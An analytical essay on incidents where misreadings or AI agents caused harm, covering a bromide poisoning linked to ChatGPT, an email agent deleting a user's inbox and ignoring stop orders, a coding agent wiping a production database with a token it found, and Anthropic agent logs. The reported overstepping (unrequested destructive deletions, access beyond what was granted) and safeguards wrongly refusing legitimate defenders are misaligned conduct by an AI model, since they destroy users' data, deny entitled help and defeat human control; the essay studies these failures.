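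The crew had planned to approach from the other direction, learned late that this would mean a delay, and accepted a different approach when they were almost at the airport. The commission blamed "ambiguities in communication between the crew and Control" for the late change, which suddenly increased the crew's workload. Both pilots then concentrated on lining up with the runway. They had never flown together before and spoke little, and the airline had chosen not to install a system that warns pilots when they are approaching the ground. The misunderstanding between the crew and Control is part of the official explanation, but the one between pilot and machine remains the most likely of several possibilities.

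### A question about replacing chloride

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself by replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. He went to an emergency department because he believed that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His doctors eventually identified the cause. The bromide in his blood had reached 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

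The man had read about the dangers of salt and noticed that all the advice concerned sodium, so he decided to cut out chloride as an experiment. According to the doctors' case report, he learned from ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors add that this substitution was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", but they were guessing, because they never saw the conversation.

The exchange could have gone in at least two ways. He may have asked what can replace chloride without saying that he wanted to eat the replacement. ChatGPT would then have answered a question about chemistry without saying which use the answer applied to, and he would have taken it as advice about food. Or he may have told ChatGPT that he wanted a substitute for table salt, and it may have suggested bromide anyway. That would be a factual error that a clearer question wouldn't have prevented.

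The doctors tested ChatGPT 3.5 themselves, asking only what chloride can be replaced with. The reply also included bromide. It contained a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The test shows that the first version is possible, but it can't rule out the second, because the doctors' question didn't mention the diet. The answer he received would also have depended on anything he had written before.

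If he did leave out his purpose, asking him "What do you want to use it for?" would probably have prevented the poisoning. The doctors presume that a medical professional would have asked. When Live Science contacted OpenAI for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say its services aren't meant for diagnosing or treating health conditions. But someone who thinks he is asking a chemistry question has no reason to think that warning applies to him.

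The man bought the bromide and ate it himself, and he had three months to find out more. A chatbot that only writes text can therefore contribute to a serious misunderstanding if its user acts on what he reads and never goes back to check.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a computer in her home and had access to her email. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that she had told the agent "Confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

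Although "confirm before acting" is slightly ambiguous, since opening an email is also an action and the user presumably didn't want to approve each one, no reasonable reading allows an agent to delete hundreds of messages without asking. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she then ordered the agent to stop, an instruction that is even harder to misread.

According to the OECD summary, the agent ignored her commands, but that may be too specific. A harness controls which parts of a long conversation the model receives, so an early instruction can be dropped before the model acts. A message sent from a phone can also wait in a queue until the agent finishes its current task. In either case, the model would have neither misread nor ignored her, because it didn't have her words when it acted. To determine what happened, an investigator would need the exact text the model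 had received when it began deleting.

The agent apologised afterwards. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes it as telling her that she was right to be upset and that it wouldn't happen again. A model can write an apology like this whatever caused the incident, so the apology doesn't help identify the cause.

Her case also exposes a practical assumption in the off-switch game, that the human's "no" always reaches the robot and takes effect. Yue's "no" failed several times before she found a way to make it work, at the computer itself.

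### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their bookings. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, described how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database, the live data its customers depend on. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match.

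The AI system tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold both the production data and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the most recent backup Crane could use was three months old. When people arrived the next morning to collect rental cars, the firms had no record of who they were.

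When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also quoted some of its rules, including one against guessing and one against destructive commands that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

Ji and colleagues attribute the deletion to an unstated scope, meaning that the agent didn't know how far its authority extended. Crane objects that the agent had rules and broke them. One of those rules gives a little support to the first view. It forbade destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code, so a very literal reader could conclude that it didn't cover deleting a volume. But the agent said in its reply that the deletion was far worse than the example in the rule, and a new employee would have understood what the rule was for.

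Stating the scope more clearly might not have helped, either. If Crane had written "work only in staging", the agent could still have acted as it did, because it treated the volume as part of staging. It was wrong about what the volume contained, which it could have checked. Some information about scope was missing between Railway and Crane, however. He had created the token to manage web addresses, and he says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete data.

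By Crane's account, the agent was wrong about a fact and did something nobody had requested. The written "confession" is weaker evidence than his title suggests. When someone asks a model to explain a disaster, it writes an explanation from the text in its context, which here included the rules and a record of the deletion. Readers can compare the rules with what the agent did, but they can't confirm from its reply that it "guessed" in the way it describes.

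6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported that three months of reservations were gone, but Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had recovered the data. At the time, someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface too, which protects users whatever the reason for a deletion, including a misreading.

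Crane also mentions a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. By Crane's account, a member of Cursor's team admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode, in which an agent is supposed to read files without changing them. If the software had enforced that limit, it wouldn't have mattered how the model interpreted the order.

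### Two vague requests at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. The examples it has published from this log are short and lightly adapted, but two of them closely resemble the benchmark tasks.

In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and copies can exist on the user's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones. Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic attributes the deletion of remote branches to "a misinterpreted instruction".

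In the other, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the jobs, chose the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else. The agent understood what the user wanted done but guessed which job she meant, and this kind of guess went wrong most often in UnderSpecBench.

Anthropic sorts these cases into four categories, none of which is for misread requests, so a count by category would hide the misreading in the log. "Overeager" agents understand the user's goal but go further than the user would approve. Agents that make "honest mistakes" misjudge what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. The other two categories cover hidden instructions from an attacker and agents with goals of their own. Anthropic calls the branch deletion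 overeager, but the agent misinterpreted the instruction, so it hadn't understood the goal.

This matters little for blocking actions, because auto mode should stop the deletion either way, but it matters for judging whether better questions would have prevented the deletion. In another example from Anthropic, better questions wouldn't have helped, because the request was already clear. Someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

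### How many of these were misreadings

A useful test is whether clearer words would have prevented the harm:

| Case | Did anyone misread a message? | Would clearer words have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Air Inter 148 | Quite probably, but unproven | Probably, on the display |
| Bromide poisoning | Possibly | Only if he hadn't mentioned food |
| Yue's inbox | No sign of it | No |
| PocketOS | No sign of it | Probably not |
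| "Clean up old branches" | Yes, by Anthropic's description | Yes |
| "Cancel my job" | Yes, if the job was the wrong one | Yes |

Investigators attributed only one of the six cases to a misreading, though three more may also be misreadings. Misreading explains the least about Yue's inbox and PocketOS, the two cases that attracted the most attention as AI disasters. An agent also reportedly deleted 48,000 files in September 2026 despite a clear instruction, which would make that case similar to Yue's.

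These proportions are a poor guide to ordinary use. A case becomes public when the loss is large, the victim notices it, and someone wants to tell the story. An agent that disobeys an emphatic order makes a better story than one that misreads a vague request, and a user who realises her request was vague may prefer to keep quiet. Misreadings therefore probably make up a larger share of all failures than of famous ones. The AgentRx annotators, who had complete records of failed test runs, attributed 9% to 15% of the failures to the agent misinterpreting the user, depending on the kind of work.

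The people who describe an incident often have a stake in how its cause is explained. Crane had lost data and was considering legal action against the companies involved. Anthropic was explaining why customers should use its new safety feature. These interests can influence which cause gets the most attention, even when the accounts are honest.

Public reports also skew towards cases in which an AI did too much, but misreading a request can do harm by withholding help too. In the summer of 2026, safeguards on AI systems reportedly misidentified the purpose of requests from people defending Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and refused the requests. A system that asks what a request is for may be unable to verify the answer, since an attacker could claim to be a defender. Clarifying questions work best when the person answering has no reason to lie, as in every other case here.
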